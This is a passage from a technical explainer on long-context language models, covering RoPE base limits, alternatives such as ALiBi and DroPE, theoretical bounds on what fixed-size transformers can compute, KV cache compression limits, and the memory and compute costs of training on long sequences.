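Each doubling of the context length multiplies the minimum RoPE base by about 3.2 on average. For an extension from 4K to 32K, the NTK-aware formula gives a base of 82,700, an eighth of the minimum for 32K.

The experiments fit the theory fairly well. Men and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4,096-token sequences with a base of only 100, and it could retrieve information only from the last 500 tokens or so. When they fine-tuned it at 32K with a base of 10,000, its usable context grew but stayed well below 32K. A base of 1 million extended it further. A 7-billion-parameter model with a base of 10,000 had nearly the same usable context as the smaller model, which suggests that model size has little effect on this limit.

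They also extended Llama 2 to 32K tokens in two ways, both of which avoid unfamiliar angles. The version with a base of 5 million answered 27% of retrieval questions correctly at 30K tokens. The other version, for which B was negative at more than 2,500 distances, answered none correctly.

Perplexity can hide this failure because most tokens are predictable from the text just before them. With a base of 500, Llama 2 kept a low perplexity even at 128K tokens but couldn't retrieve information from 1K. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for YaRN without fine-tuning on long texts. At up to twice the trained length, perplexity stayed flat, but the model retrieved about as little as it would have with the earlier text cut off. YaRN's good results at long range therefore depend on the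 fine-tuning.

The minimum base is approximate. Information can travel through several layers, so a model may reach further than a single layer does, as Men and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2 used a base of 10,000 at 4,096 tokens, below the table's minimum of 27,000.

Apertus 1.5, an open model from a group of Swiss universities and a national computing center, combines these methods. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes extending its context window from 8,192 tokens to 262,144 in four steps, each with 50 to 63 billion tokens of training. Across these steps, the base rises from 500,000 to 4 million and the scaling factor, which corresponds to s, rises from 8 to 32.

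A base of 4 million is only a ninth of the minimum for 256K. But if the scaling factor slows the slowest pairs by the usual 32-fold, then with a head size of 128 the slowest pair turns as slowly as it would with a base of about 135 million. So the base and the scaling factor have to match. During development, a conversion program dropped the scaling factor without warning, and the converted models did worse in tests than the originals.

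### Rounding errors and limits on a larger base

The base can also be too large. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) gives both a minimum base, which depends on the number of layers, and a maximum set by rounding. If a pair rotates too slowly, rounding erases the change from one token to the next. With a base of 4 million and a head size of 128, the slowest pair turns by 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ radians per token, while 32-bit numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If the pair turned 32 times more slowly, its steps would be lost to rounding. This probably does little harm by itself, since the fast pairs still separate neighboring tokens.

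Lower precision causes errors much sooner. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, has only 8 significant binary digits. Near a million, it can only represent whole numbers 4,096 apart, so thousands of neighboring tokens would share a position. Software can avoid this by calculating the angles in 32 bits, but it often rounds the rotated queries and keys to 16 bits afterwards. Haonan Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that with bfloat16, position no longer affects scores only through the distance between tokens. The error grew with the length of the context, and the first token contributed much of it.

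Even with exact arithmetic, it is hard for RoPE both to keep a query's preference for one key over another stable and to distinguish positions. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) analyze this conflict in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*. Fast-rotating pairs of dimensions make the scores fluctuate with distance and can reverse the preference, so that "country" attends more to "chair" than to "France". Slow-rotating pairs keep the preference stable but hardly distinguish adjacent positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a context length beyond which a given preference can't be both stable and sensitive to position.

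The proof concerns fixed vectors in a single head, so a model may avoid this limit by using some heads for content and others for position. In tests on 49 task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversed preferences and retrieval tasks from insensitivity to position. Adjusting the strength of the fast pairs, without any training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the largest gains Wu and colleagues observed, but they suggest that these models don't make full use of what RoPE allows.

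### ALiBi, NoPE and DroPE

ALiBi, which Press, Smith and Lewis introduced in 2021, has no rotations. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ − μ(i − j)

Each head has its own fixed slope μ and lowers a token's attention score by μ times the token's distance. This formula works at any length, and perplexity stays low on texts longer than those in training, but distant tokens get very little attention. Even with a slope of 1/256, the gentlest in a model with eight heads, the score of a token 10,000 positions back drops by 39, which multiplies its weight by about 10⁻¹⁷.

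A model can also work without any position encoding, an approach called NoPE. It still gets some information about position because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly and the first token has a recognizable value, that value reaches token i with a weight of 1/i, and later layers can work out i from that weight.

NoPE models still learn more slowly than RoPE models. Gelberg and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens and found that the RoPE model predicted text better throughout training. They attribute this to the start of training, when all token vectors are nearly alike. Without position information, the tokens then get nearly equal attention, which gives training little signal for forming patterns such as "attend to the previous token". RoPE makes such patterns available from the start.

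The DroPE method uses RoPE for most of training and then removes it. One model trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE, then on a final 2 billion without it at the same text length. It predicted text within that length as well as a model that kept RoPE throughout. The table shows how often each kind of model found hidden facts in texts twice as long as any in training.

| Method | Several keys queried | One key among many | Several values for one key |
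| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE with interpolation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE with a larger base | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| ALiBi | 5.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| NoPE | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| Mix of RoPE and NoPE layers | 5.2% | 25.6% | 20.6% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

DroPE did best on all three tasks but still failed more than half the time. It also worked on existing models. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model with a trained length of 2,048 tokens, recovered over 95% of its original performance after fewer than 5 billion tokens of training without RoPE. On a set of long-context tasks, the resulting model averaged 30.5 points, compared with 19.9 for YaRN. For Llama 2 7B, the averages on a similar set were 26.1 and 19.1.

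The comparison favors DroPE somewhat, because the RoPE models had no fine-tuning after their encodings changed. Developers normally fine-tune on long texts, and the experiments don't show whether DroPE would still have an advantage after that. The largest model in these tests had 7 billion parameters.

A less drastic option is to weaken only the slowest pairs, the ones that reach unfamiliar angles. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tapers them off, because a sharp cutoff would introduce new fluctuations in the scores. The paper reports gains at lengths of up to 256K tokens.

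### Llama 4 Scout

Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, was trained at a length of 256K tokens, but Meta advertised a window of 10 million, nearly 40 times as long. Three of every four layers use RoPE and attend only within chunks of 8,192 tokens. Every fourth layer uses full attention and no position encoding. These layers also rescale attention on long inputs.

In this design, the RoPE layers never compare tokens more than 8,192 positions apart, so the angles stay within the range used in training, however long the text is. The full-attention layers don't use angles. The position encoding therefore sets no limit at 256K or 10 million tokens. Meta supported the claim with tests in which the model retrieved a single hidden fact and with measurements of how well it predicted code over 10 million tokens.

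Independent results were much worse, even at modest lengths. On Fiction.LiveBench, a set of questions about long stories, Scout answered about 16% correctly at 120,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 91%. Faulty setups may explain part of the gap, because the test took place soon after the release, when Meta was attributing uneven results to hosting companies' software.

Since 120,000 tokens is less than half of Scout's trained length, unfamiliar distances can't explain the low score. The chunks may have contributed, because in three quarters of the layers the first token of a chunk can't attend to the token just before it. Any connection across the boundary therefore depends on the remaining layers.

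## What a model of fixed depth and width can compute over a long input

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers and a width of 4,096, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Both have a window of a million tokens. GPT-3 was deeper and wider than both, but its window was only 2,048 tokens. So a model's depth and width don't determine its maximum number of tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, both models were trained at the same sequence lengths, which rose from 4K to 16K, 64K and finally 1M tokens. This shared training explains their equal windows better than their size does.

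Depth and width still affect how much computation and memory each token takes, and they limit what a model can compute from a text that fits in its window. For some tasks, no choice of weights would let a model of a given size get every answer right. Researchers have proved several limits of this kind, but most concern idealized tasks, models with a single layer, or texts far longer than any real one.

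### How attention weakens in a long text

The weights in an attention head always sum to 1, so many irrelevant tokens can together draw most of the attention away from a relevant one. Suppose the score of one relevant token exceeds the scores of n − 1 others, all equal, by Δ. The softmax then gives it the weight

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

The token keeps half the weight if its lead Δ is ln(n − 1). The table shows how much weight the token keeps if the lead stays at 8.3, and the lead it would need to keep half.

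| Context length (tokens) | Weight with a lead of 8.3 | Lead needed for half the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 50% | 8.3 |
| 32,768 | 11% | 10.4 |
| 131,072 | 3% | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 13.8 |

The required lead grows by only 0.69 for each doubling of the text, but it has no upper limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the scores are bounded. A transformer starts from a finite vocabulary and applies continuous functions and weighted averages, which keep its vectors within fixed bounds however long the text is. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no token in a text of n tokens can receive more than e^δ / n of the attention. Every weight in a full-attention head therefore approaches zero as the text grows.

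They also measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in two of Google's small Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Even if all the other tokens had the lowest score, a lead of 5.8 would give the top token only about 8% of the weight. The widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7, and a lead of 14.8 could give the top token half the weight among 2.6 million tokens. So a few heads could single out one token in a million, but a typical head couldn't single out one in 4,000. This may not matter for many heads, since their function can be to average over many tokens.

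Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, the largest in training, but 53.8% on 1,024 items and 12.4% on 16,384. Accuracy fell partly because attention weakens in larger sets and partly because a wrong item is more likely to get the highest score. A correction that sharpens attention when it is spread too widely raised accuracy on 16,384 items only to 14.0%.

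### Scaling the scores with length

Since the required lead grows with the logarithm of the length, a natural remedy is to multiply the scores by ln n. Chiang and Cholak proposed this in 2022. In the version of Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, the multiplier is s ln n, and each head learns its own s. The weight of the relevant token becomes

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)n^(−sΔ))

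As the text grows, the weight approaches 1 if sΔ is greater than 1 and 0 if it is less than 1. With s = 0.43, which Nakanishi uses as an illustration, a token needs an original lead of about 2.3 to keep half the weight at any length.

Too much scaling is also harmful. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyzed a simplified model in which ln n is the critical rate. If the scaling is weaker than this, all the token vectors collapse toward a single direction, and if it is stronger, each token attends only to itself and receives no information from the others. They see this as a justification for the adjustments in YaRN and in Alibaba's Qwen models.

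However, the critical rate depends on how the keys are distributed. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) assumes random keys in a space of k dimensions. As the text grows, more keys fall close to the query, so attention has to become sharper to pick out the nearest. The critical rate is then n^(2/(k − 1)). With five dimensions, this is the square root of n, which grows 16-fold between 4,096 and a million tokens, while ln n grows only 1.7-fold. One rule may therefore not suit every head.

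Sparse selection avoids much of the problem, because the softmax covers only the entries the layer reads. In the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that select 1,024 entries and add 128 recent tokens, an entry needs a lead of about 7.0 to keep half the weight, even in a million-token text. The indexer still has to find the entry among 262,144, but the entry only has to rank in the top 1,024.

### What one layer can bring together

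In each layer, an attention head gives each token one vector of dₕ numbers, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. With H heads, each token receives H × dₕ numbers, which is usually about the model's width. Several proofs use this bottleneck to show limits on what a single layer can compute.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied questions that combine two facts. Suppose a prompt names the mother of each of n people, then gives the profession of each of n women, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. If the layer calculates with p-bit numbers, it can't answer every such question correctly when

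H(dₕ + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof works by counting bits. The layer's output for "John" is a weighted average over the whole prompt. In each head, the list of professions contributes dₕ numbers to the weighted sum and one to the total the head divides by. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(dₕ + 1)p bits. These bits can't depend on who John's mother is, because the tokens haven't exchanged any information before the first layer.

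If there are n women and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them all apart requires n log₂ n bits. With fewer bits, at least two lists make the same contribution. These lists differ in the profession of at least one woman. If she is John's mother, the layer gives the same answer for both lists, so it must be wrong for one of them. With four women and four professions, for example, there are 256 possible lists, but a seven-bit contribution has only 128 possible values.

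A layer of Llama 3 70B has 64 heads of size 128. With 16-bit numbers, the left side of the inequality is about 132,000 bits, so the limit applies once n exceeds about 10,000. The theorem is stronger than a pure worst-case result because it also gives a minimum error rate for random lists and questions, which is 18% at n = 20,000. But it covers only one layer, and in principle two are enough, since the first can find John's mother and the second can look up her profession.

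Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, found that matching triples is much harder for one attention layer than matching pairs. Given a list of N whole numbers, one head of size 3 can determine, for every number x, whether the list contains a number y such that x + y is a multiple of M. It scores each pair in proportion to cos(2π(x + y)/M), which is highest exactly when x + y is a multiple of M. To determine whether the list contains two numbers y and z such that x + y + z is a multiple of M, one layer needs H × dₕ × p to grow almost in proportion to N.

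The proof for triples concerns the worst case, and ordinary language may rarely contain such a task. Sanford and colleagues point out that a subject, verb and object are usually close together, and they show that attention can find triples within a short stretch of text with far fewer resources. They suspect that adding layers would not make the general task easy, but they have not proved it. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) gives a similar bound on single layers for three more familiar tasks: deciding whether a network is connected, finding a shortest path and detecting a cycle.

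In the same paper, Sanford and colleagues also show that a head needs a size roughly proportional to q to average any q tokens the input specifies. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a narrow head can look up a few items in a very long text, but not many at once.

### Several layers

For models with more than one layer, earlier proofs of such limits relied on unproven conjectures. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first that doesn't. Their task is a chain of L lookups, in which each answer is needed for the next. The prompt lists the facts in reverse order, so the tokens that hold the last fact can't attend to the earlier links in the chain. A model with L layers fails at this task if

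H × dₕ × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

With L + 1 layers, a very small model can solve it. One more layer can therefore replace a large increase in width.

The inequality has no practical effect at current prompt lengths. For one layer and a million tokens, the right side is 2.4, and it is even smaller for deeper models. A single layer as wide as that of Llama 3 70B would satisfy the inequality only once prompts reached about 10⁸² tokens. The theorem describes how requirements grow as inputs become arbitrarily long, so it can't explain why a model with dozens of layers makes mistakes at 100,000 tokens.

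State-space models, which carry a fixed-size state through the text, face a stricter bound on a similar task. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves that for a model with L layers to complete a chain of L + 3 lookups in tables of size N, the square of the state's dimension, times the precision, has to grow at least in proportion to N/L³. For a fixed number of layers, this bound is proportional to N rather than to a tiny power of N.

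### Depth that grows with the logarithm of length

Suppose a text lists n rearrangements of five cups in a row. A person would find the final order by applying the rearrangements one after another. A transformer with fewer than n layers can't do this in one pass, but it can combine neighboring pairs of rearrangements in parallel. Eight rearrangements become four, then two, then one, so three rounds are enough. In general, the number of rounds is log₂ n, rounded up.

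Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup task for every n. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, and the conjecture is that the cup task lies outside it. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the circuits grow at most polynomially with the input and each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. The limit holds even if the transformer's width grows polynomially. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends it to numbers of polynomially growing precision, which give the model more room for intermediate values but no fundamentally stronger operations. The conjecture is separate from SETH, the hypothesis that OpenAI's proof refuted.

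Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that slowly growing depth is enough. Their result covers all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize while reading a text once. For an input of n tokens, a transformer needs at most

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Every four additional layers double the length. The table applies the formula to the depths of several models.

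| Model | Layers | Length the formula guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 512 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 16,384 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 262,144 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | about 1.1 billion |

Merrill and Sabharwal give somewhat higher figures, such as 440,000 tokens for 80 layers, because they don't round the logarithm up. These lengths are not maximums, since different weights might need fewer layers. A trained model also might not be able to do the task at these lengths. The proof assumes that all attention goes to the highest-scoring tokens, but real attention weakens with length, and the DeepSeek models don't use full attention.

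Training experiments agree fairly well with the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence that each could track with at least 95% accuracy. Among models of width 512 with 6 to 24 layers, the results fit the line

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

By this fit, 12 layers can handle about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. With the depth fixed at 6 layers, each doubling of the width between 128 and 1,024 added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to match a 24-layer model. No sequence was longer than 1,024, so it is uncertain how far the fit holds beyond that length.

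Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, a task that resembles following a long chain of inferences. After each round, the model has found all connections up to twice as long as before. For n points, the construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Much less depth would not be enough if a widely used conjecture about parallel computing is true, according to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024).

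In this construction, the context window limits the size of the network long before the number of layers does. For a network of n points, the input contains n² tokens that describe the network and n³ blank tokens that serve as working space, so about a hundred points fill a million-token window. A hundred points need only 32 layers. By the layer formula alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers would be enough for two million points.

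Some tasks appear to need more than logarithmic depth. If another standard conjecture is true, these include solving general systems of linear inequalities and computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit.

### Written-out reasoning

All these limits on depth apply to a model that answers immediately. If it writes out intermediate steps, each new token passes through all the layers again and can use the results of earlier steps. In the cup task, the model can write down the new order after every rearrangement. Each step then depends only on the latest order and the next rearrangement, so a small fixed number of layers is enough. For the chain of lookups, Chen, Peng and Wu show that one layer is enough if the model writes down L intermediate results.

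A fixed-depth transformer that writes only about log n steps still can't go beyond TC⁰, so the number of steps has to grow faster than log n. By contrast, log n layers would be enough to solve both the cup task and the network task. Writing one step per rearrangement would take at least 500,000 output tokens for a list of 500,000 rearrangements, while most leading models can generate only about 128,000 in one response.

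If a model can write enough intermediate steps, its size doesn't limit which problems it can solve. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) considers transformers of fixed size and precision that use only the latest s tokens. They can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve with memory proportional to s, provided that s is at least the length of the input. The context window thus acts as the computer's memory. A token from a vocabulary of 128K entries holds 17 bits, so a million tokens hold about 2 MB.

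Simulating t steps of a Turing machine this way, with a window of s tokens, takes roughly t × s written tokens, so a million steps with a million-token window would take on the order of a trillion. The theorem also concerns weights constructed for this purpose rather than learned from text.

Other proofs that transformers can carry out any computation let the window or the precision grow with the problem. *Position* (2026) argues that these proofs describe a series of ever larger models rather than one model. A real system has a fixed window, so what it can compute over a very long task depends on how the surrounding software manages the context, for example by compacting it.

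### How far the cache can shrink

If the window serves as memory, the size of the key-value cache determines how much physical storage that memory needs. Haris and Onak (2025) proved in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* that there is a limit to how far any method can compress the cache and still reproduce full attention on every input. For n tokens with keys and values of dₕ numbers each, any algorithm that reliably approximates the output needs at least some constant times n × dₕ bits of memory. The result assumes that dₕ is at least a constant times log n.

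The proof uses attention to store a table. Each token's value holds one row of dₕ bits, and the keys are nearly perpendicular to each other. After the algorithm compresses the cache, it receives a query vector pointing in the direction of one key. If the vector is long enough, that key gets nearly all the attention, and the output reveals the matching row. The algorithm didn't have the query when it compressed the cache, so it had to keep every row retrievable. By a known theorem about communication, this takes memory proportional to the size of the whole table.

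Attention in this example is as sparse as it can be, since a single token receives almost all the weight. Sparsity therefore allows a smaller cache only if an algorithm can also predict which tokens later queries will need.

The bound allows large constant-factor savings, like those in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An ordinary cache with 16-bit numbers takes 32 × n × dₕ bits for each key-value head. The bound does not apply to sliding windows and linear attention because they replace full attention with a different calculation. For a window of W tokens, Haris and Onak show that memory proportional to W × dₕ is enough.

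They also prove that if the scores a program computes are fixed in advance, it needs time proportional to n × dₕ for the last token in the worst case. A program that selects scores as it runs can be faster. Haris and Onak cite a search for the nearest keys that takes time proportional to dₕ√n, where √n is a thousand when n is a million.

Both proofs concern the worst case, and Haris and Onak leave open whether a much smaller cache could work on typical inputs. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) addresses part of this question. It calculates the smallest achievable error for a given cache size when later queries follow a certain distribution, and shows that even partial information about that distribution can make a lower error possible. This may help explain why DeepSeek trains its models with compressed caches rather than compressing them afterwards, because the weights can adapt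 during training to keep the information that later queries tend to need.

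## The cost of training on long sequences

Training a model on a sequence takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it as a prompt, and many times as much memory. Developers therefore leave long sequences to a late stage of training.

### Activation memory

Training on a sequence starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts every next token. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a model that uses N weights per token needs about 6N FLOPs per token in training, compared with 2N for the forward pass alone. The arithmetic of attention also roughly triples.

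The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. If part of a layer computes y = Wx for each token t, then the gradient for the weights W is

∂loss/∂W = Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ

where xₜ is the input for token t and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output yₜ. The program only learns gₜ when the backward pass reaches that layer, so it has to keep xₜ for every token until then. These stored intermediate results are called activations. In prefill, a GPU can discard most of a layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them, and keep only the keys and values. It can also process the prompt in pieces.

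In a standard layer, the program stores about 16 × d numbers per token. Five vectors of length d are the inputs to the two normalization steps, the attention matrices, the matrix that combines the heads, and the feed-forward network. The query, key and value take another 3d. The feed-forward network's expanded vector takes 8d, because the program keeps it both before and after the nonlinear function. At two bytes per number, a sequence of n tokens needs

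activation memory ≈ 32Ldn bytes

The formula assumes FlashAttention, which avoids storing the attention scores. For Llama 3 70B, it gives 21 MB per token, 64 times as much as the key-value cache. The model's layers differ slightly from the standard ones, but the total is nearly the same.

| Sequence length (tokens) | All activations | Only the input of each layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 172 GB | 11 GB |
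| 131,072 | 2.7 TB | 172 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 21 TB | 1.3 TB |

The activations for a single million-token sequence would fill the memory of 262 H100s. The weights, their gradients and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight typically take another 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 TB for this model, regardless of sequence length.

### Recomputation

A program can save most of this memory by keeping only the input of each layer (the last column of the table). When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer forward again from its saved input, computes the gradients from the rebuilt activations, and then discards those activations. It needs the full activations of only one layer at a time, which take 262 GB for a million tokens. But it does the forward pass twice, which increases the total arithmetic by about a third.

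A training program can also recompute only some results. At a million tokens, attention accounts for most of the arithmetic in Llama 3 70B, so repeating it adds a lot of computation. Storing the output of attention in every layer takes another 1.3 TB of memory, but the program then only has to repeat the steps around it, which take much less computation. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a tool that lets an engineer mark individual results for recomputation. The software finds the smallest set of operations that rebuilds each result and inserts those operations just before the backward pass uses that result.

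Another option is offloading, which moves activations to the computer's ordinary memory and fetches them back later, but the transfers can slow training considerably. According to *Untied Ulysses* (2026), a method called FPDT could train Llama 3 8B on sequences of 4 million tokens with eight H100s, but frequent transfers between GPU and CPU made it much slower than methods that keep the data on the GPUs.

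### Splitting a sequence across GPUs

Even with recomputation, a long sequence may not fit on one GPU. Data parallelism, the most common way to use many GPUs, gives each GPU different sequences, so it doesn't help when a single sequence is too large.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices instead, and each GPU computes a slice of every layer. The GPUs still hold identical copies of the vectors that pass from one part of a layer to the next. Sequence parallelism removes these copies by having each GPU store the vectors of only some tokens. The group collects the vectors just before a matrix multiplication. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, note that this exchange happens in every layer and is fast only among GPUs that share a high-speed connection, which limits the size of the group.

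Context parallelism splits the text across GPUs throughout the model, so each of G GPUs stores 1/G of the sequence's activations. The weight matrices process each token separately, so most of the computation requires no exchange of activations between GPUs. Only attention needs information from the rest of the text, and the GPUs can exchange it in several ways.

In the simplest version, each GPU computes the keys and values for its own tokens, then collects the rest from the other GPUs. Grouped-query attention keeps the keys and values fairly small. In Llama 3 70B, they take up 4.1 GB per layer for a million tokens. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 this way, splitting each sequence of 65,536 tokens across eight GPUs, with 8,192 tokens on each. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute chose this version because it easily accommodates irregular attention patterns,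 such as sliding windows.

Ring Attention, which researchers at Berkeley introduced in 2023, splits the keys and values across a ring of GPUs so that no single GPU has to hold them all. Each GPU keeps its own queries and computes attention over the block of keys and values it currently holds, while passing that block to the next GPU and receiving another from the previous one. Each GPU combines its results with the same running softmax that FlashAttention uses. After as many rounds as there are GPUs, each GPU has processed every block. If the computation on a block takes longer than the transfer, the exchange adds almost no time.

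Because tokens attend only to earlier ones, splitting a text in order across GPUs gives them very unequal work. If four GPUs each take a quarter, the first computes 1/16 of the attention scores and the last computes 7/16. A common remedy is to cut the text into eight pieces and give each GPU an early piece and a late one: 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, or 4 and 5. Each GPU then computes a quarter of the scores.

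Ulysses, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, divides attention among GPUs by head. Before attention, every GPU sends data to every other in an all-to-all exchange, so that each has the whole text for some of the heads instead of part of the text for all of them. Each GPU then runs ordinary attention on its heads, and a second exchange restores the original division. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports using this method for a long-context extension of 100 billion tokens. The number of heads limits how many GPUs can take part. Llama 3 70B has only eight key-value heads, so a group of more than eight GPUs would have to duplicate some of them.

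At several million tokens, the main limit is the temporary memory Ulysses needs for queries, keys, values and exchanges between GPUs. *Untied Ulysses* describes a version that processes a few heads at a time and reuses the space. This version trained Llama 3 8B on sequences of 5 million tokens with eight H100s. Above 2 million tokens, it ran at about the same speed as ordinary Ulysses at lengths both could handle. By the formula, the layer inputs alone would take 1.3 TB at 5 million tokens, twice the memory of eight H100s, so the program can't have kept all of them on the GPUs.

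Compressed attention complicates dividing a sequence among GPUs, because a group of tokens that the model merges into one entry may be split between two GPUs. In DeepSeek's training program, each GPU first sends its last few uncompressed entries to the next GPU, which completes the group. The GPUs then exchange only the compressed entries, which reduces the amount of data they transfer.

With enough GPUs, context parallelism largely solves the memory problem. In the *BurstEngine* (2025) experiments, each GPU held 32K tokens, so the sequence grew with the number of GPUs. On a single server, memory use per GPU stayed about the same as sequences got longer. Eight servers could train on sequences of 2 million tokens at 52.7% of the GPUs' peak speed.

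The amount of arithmetic still grows with sequence length. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-trillion-parameter model on 512 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, with about 4 million tokens in every step, and varied only how they divided those tokens into sequences.

| Sequence length | Sequences per step | GPUs per sequence | Time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8K | 512 | 1 | 5.1 s |
| 64K | 64 | 8 | 7.0 s |
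| 256K | 16 | 32 | 12.4 s |
| 1M | 4 | 128 | 35.8 s |

Training on the same number of tokens took seven times as long at a sequence length of 1M as at 8K, although memory use per GPU hardly changed. Softmax attention rose from 3% to 64% of the GPUs' activity. Exchanging data between GPUs also added to the slowdown at 1M, because the data had to cross slower connections and the exchange almost never overlapped with computation. Some of the model's layers use linear attention, so a model with full attention in every layer would probably have slowed down more.

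### Packing documents and balancing the work

Most documents are much shorter than the longest training sequences, so developers pack several into one sequence. The usual method joins documents end to end and cuts the result at fixed intervals, which splits many documents. Best-fit packing instead combines documents that fill a sequence with few cuts and little empty space. *Olmo 3* reports that this method clearly improved performance on long-context tests.

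Developers often apply a mask that prevents tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. The number of attention scores then depends on the lengths of the documents, not the length of the sequence. A single document of 131,072 tokens requires 8.6 billion scores per head in each layer, while sixteen documents of 8,192 tokens require 0.54 billion in total. Training Llama 3 70B on the single document would take about twice as much arithmetic overall as training it on the sixteen shorter ones.

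GPUs whose sequences contain many short documents have to wait for those whose sequences contain a long one, because the program can't combine the gradients and update the weights until every GPU has finished. The program can balance the work by estimating each sequence's load from the squares of its document lengths, then distributing the sequences so that each group of GPUs gets a similar total. Within a sequence, it can cut each document separately into early and late pieces instead of cutting the sequence as a whole.

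*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes splitting extremely long documents in advance so that their tokens are spread evenly over the training steps. Loading all the images in a very long sequence could overwhelm one machine, so DeepSeek also divides the images among the GPUs that share the sequence.

Masking can save a great deal of computation if the software skips the masked scores. Xu and colleagues report that with masking under context parallelism, training Apertus 1.5 on sequences of 131,072 tokens took roughly as much compute as training Apertus 1.0 on sequences of 65,536. The speeds for the 8-billion-parameter models are fairly consistent with this. Apertus 1.5 processed 1,449 tokens per second per GPU at the longer length, compared with about 1,800 for Apertus 1.0 at the shorter one. At 65,536 tokens, Apertus 1.5 processed 2,671 tokens per second per GPU.

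*Apertus* (2025) reports that the earlier model's training also prevented attention between documents. The improvement may therefore come from skipping masked scores when a sequence is split among GPUs, rather than from the mask itself. The saving also depends on document length. More than half of the tokens in each extension step of Apertus 1.5 came from the ordinary training mixture, in which most documents are short. The saving would have been much smaller with a collection of books.

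### Why models train on short sequences first

Developers train models on short sequences first, mainly to save compute. Most of what a model learns about language and facts requires only a few thousand tokens of context, so there is little reason to use long-range attention for trillions of tokens of pretraining.

Long sequences also reduce the variety of text in each training step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on up to 75.5 million tokens per step, enough for about 18,400 sequences of 4K tokens but only 72 of 1M. If each sequence were a single document, 72 documents would give a noisier estimate of the gradient than 18,400 excerpts from different sources. Thousands of GPUs would also have to share those 72 sequences, which would make it harder to keep them all busy. Packing short documents into each long sequence restores some of the variety, but the packed documents lack the long-range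 connections that long-context training is meant to teach.

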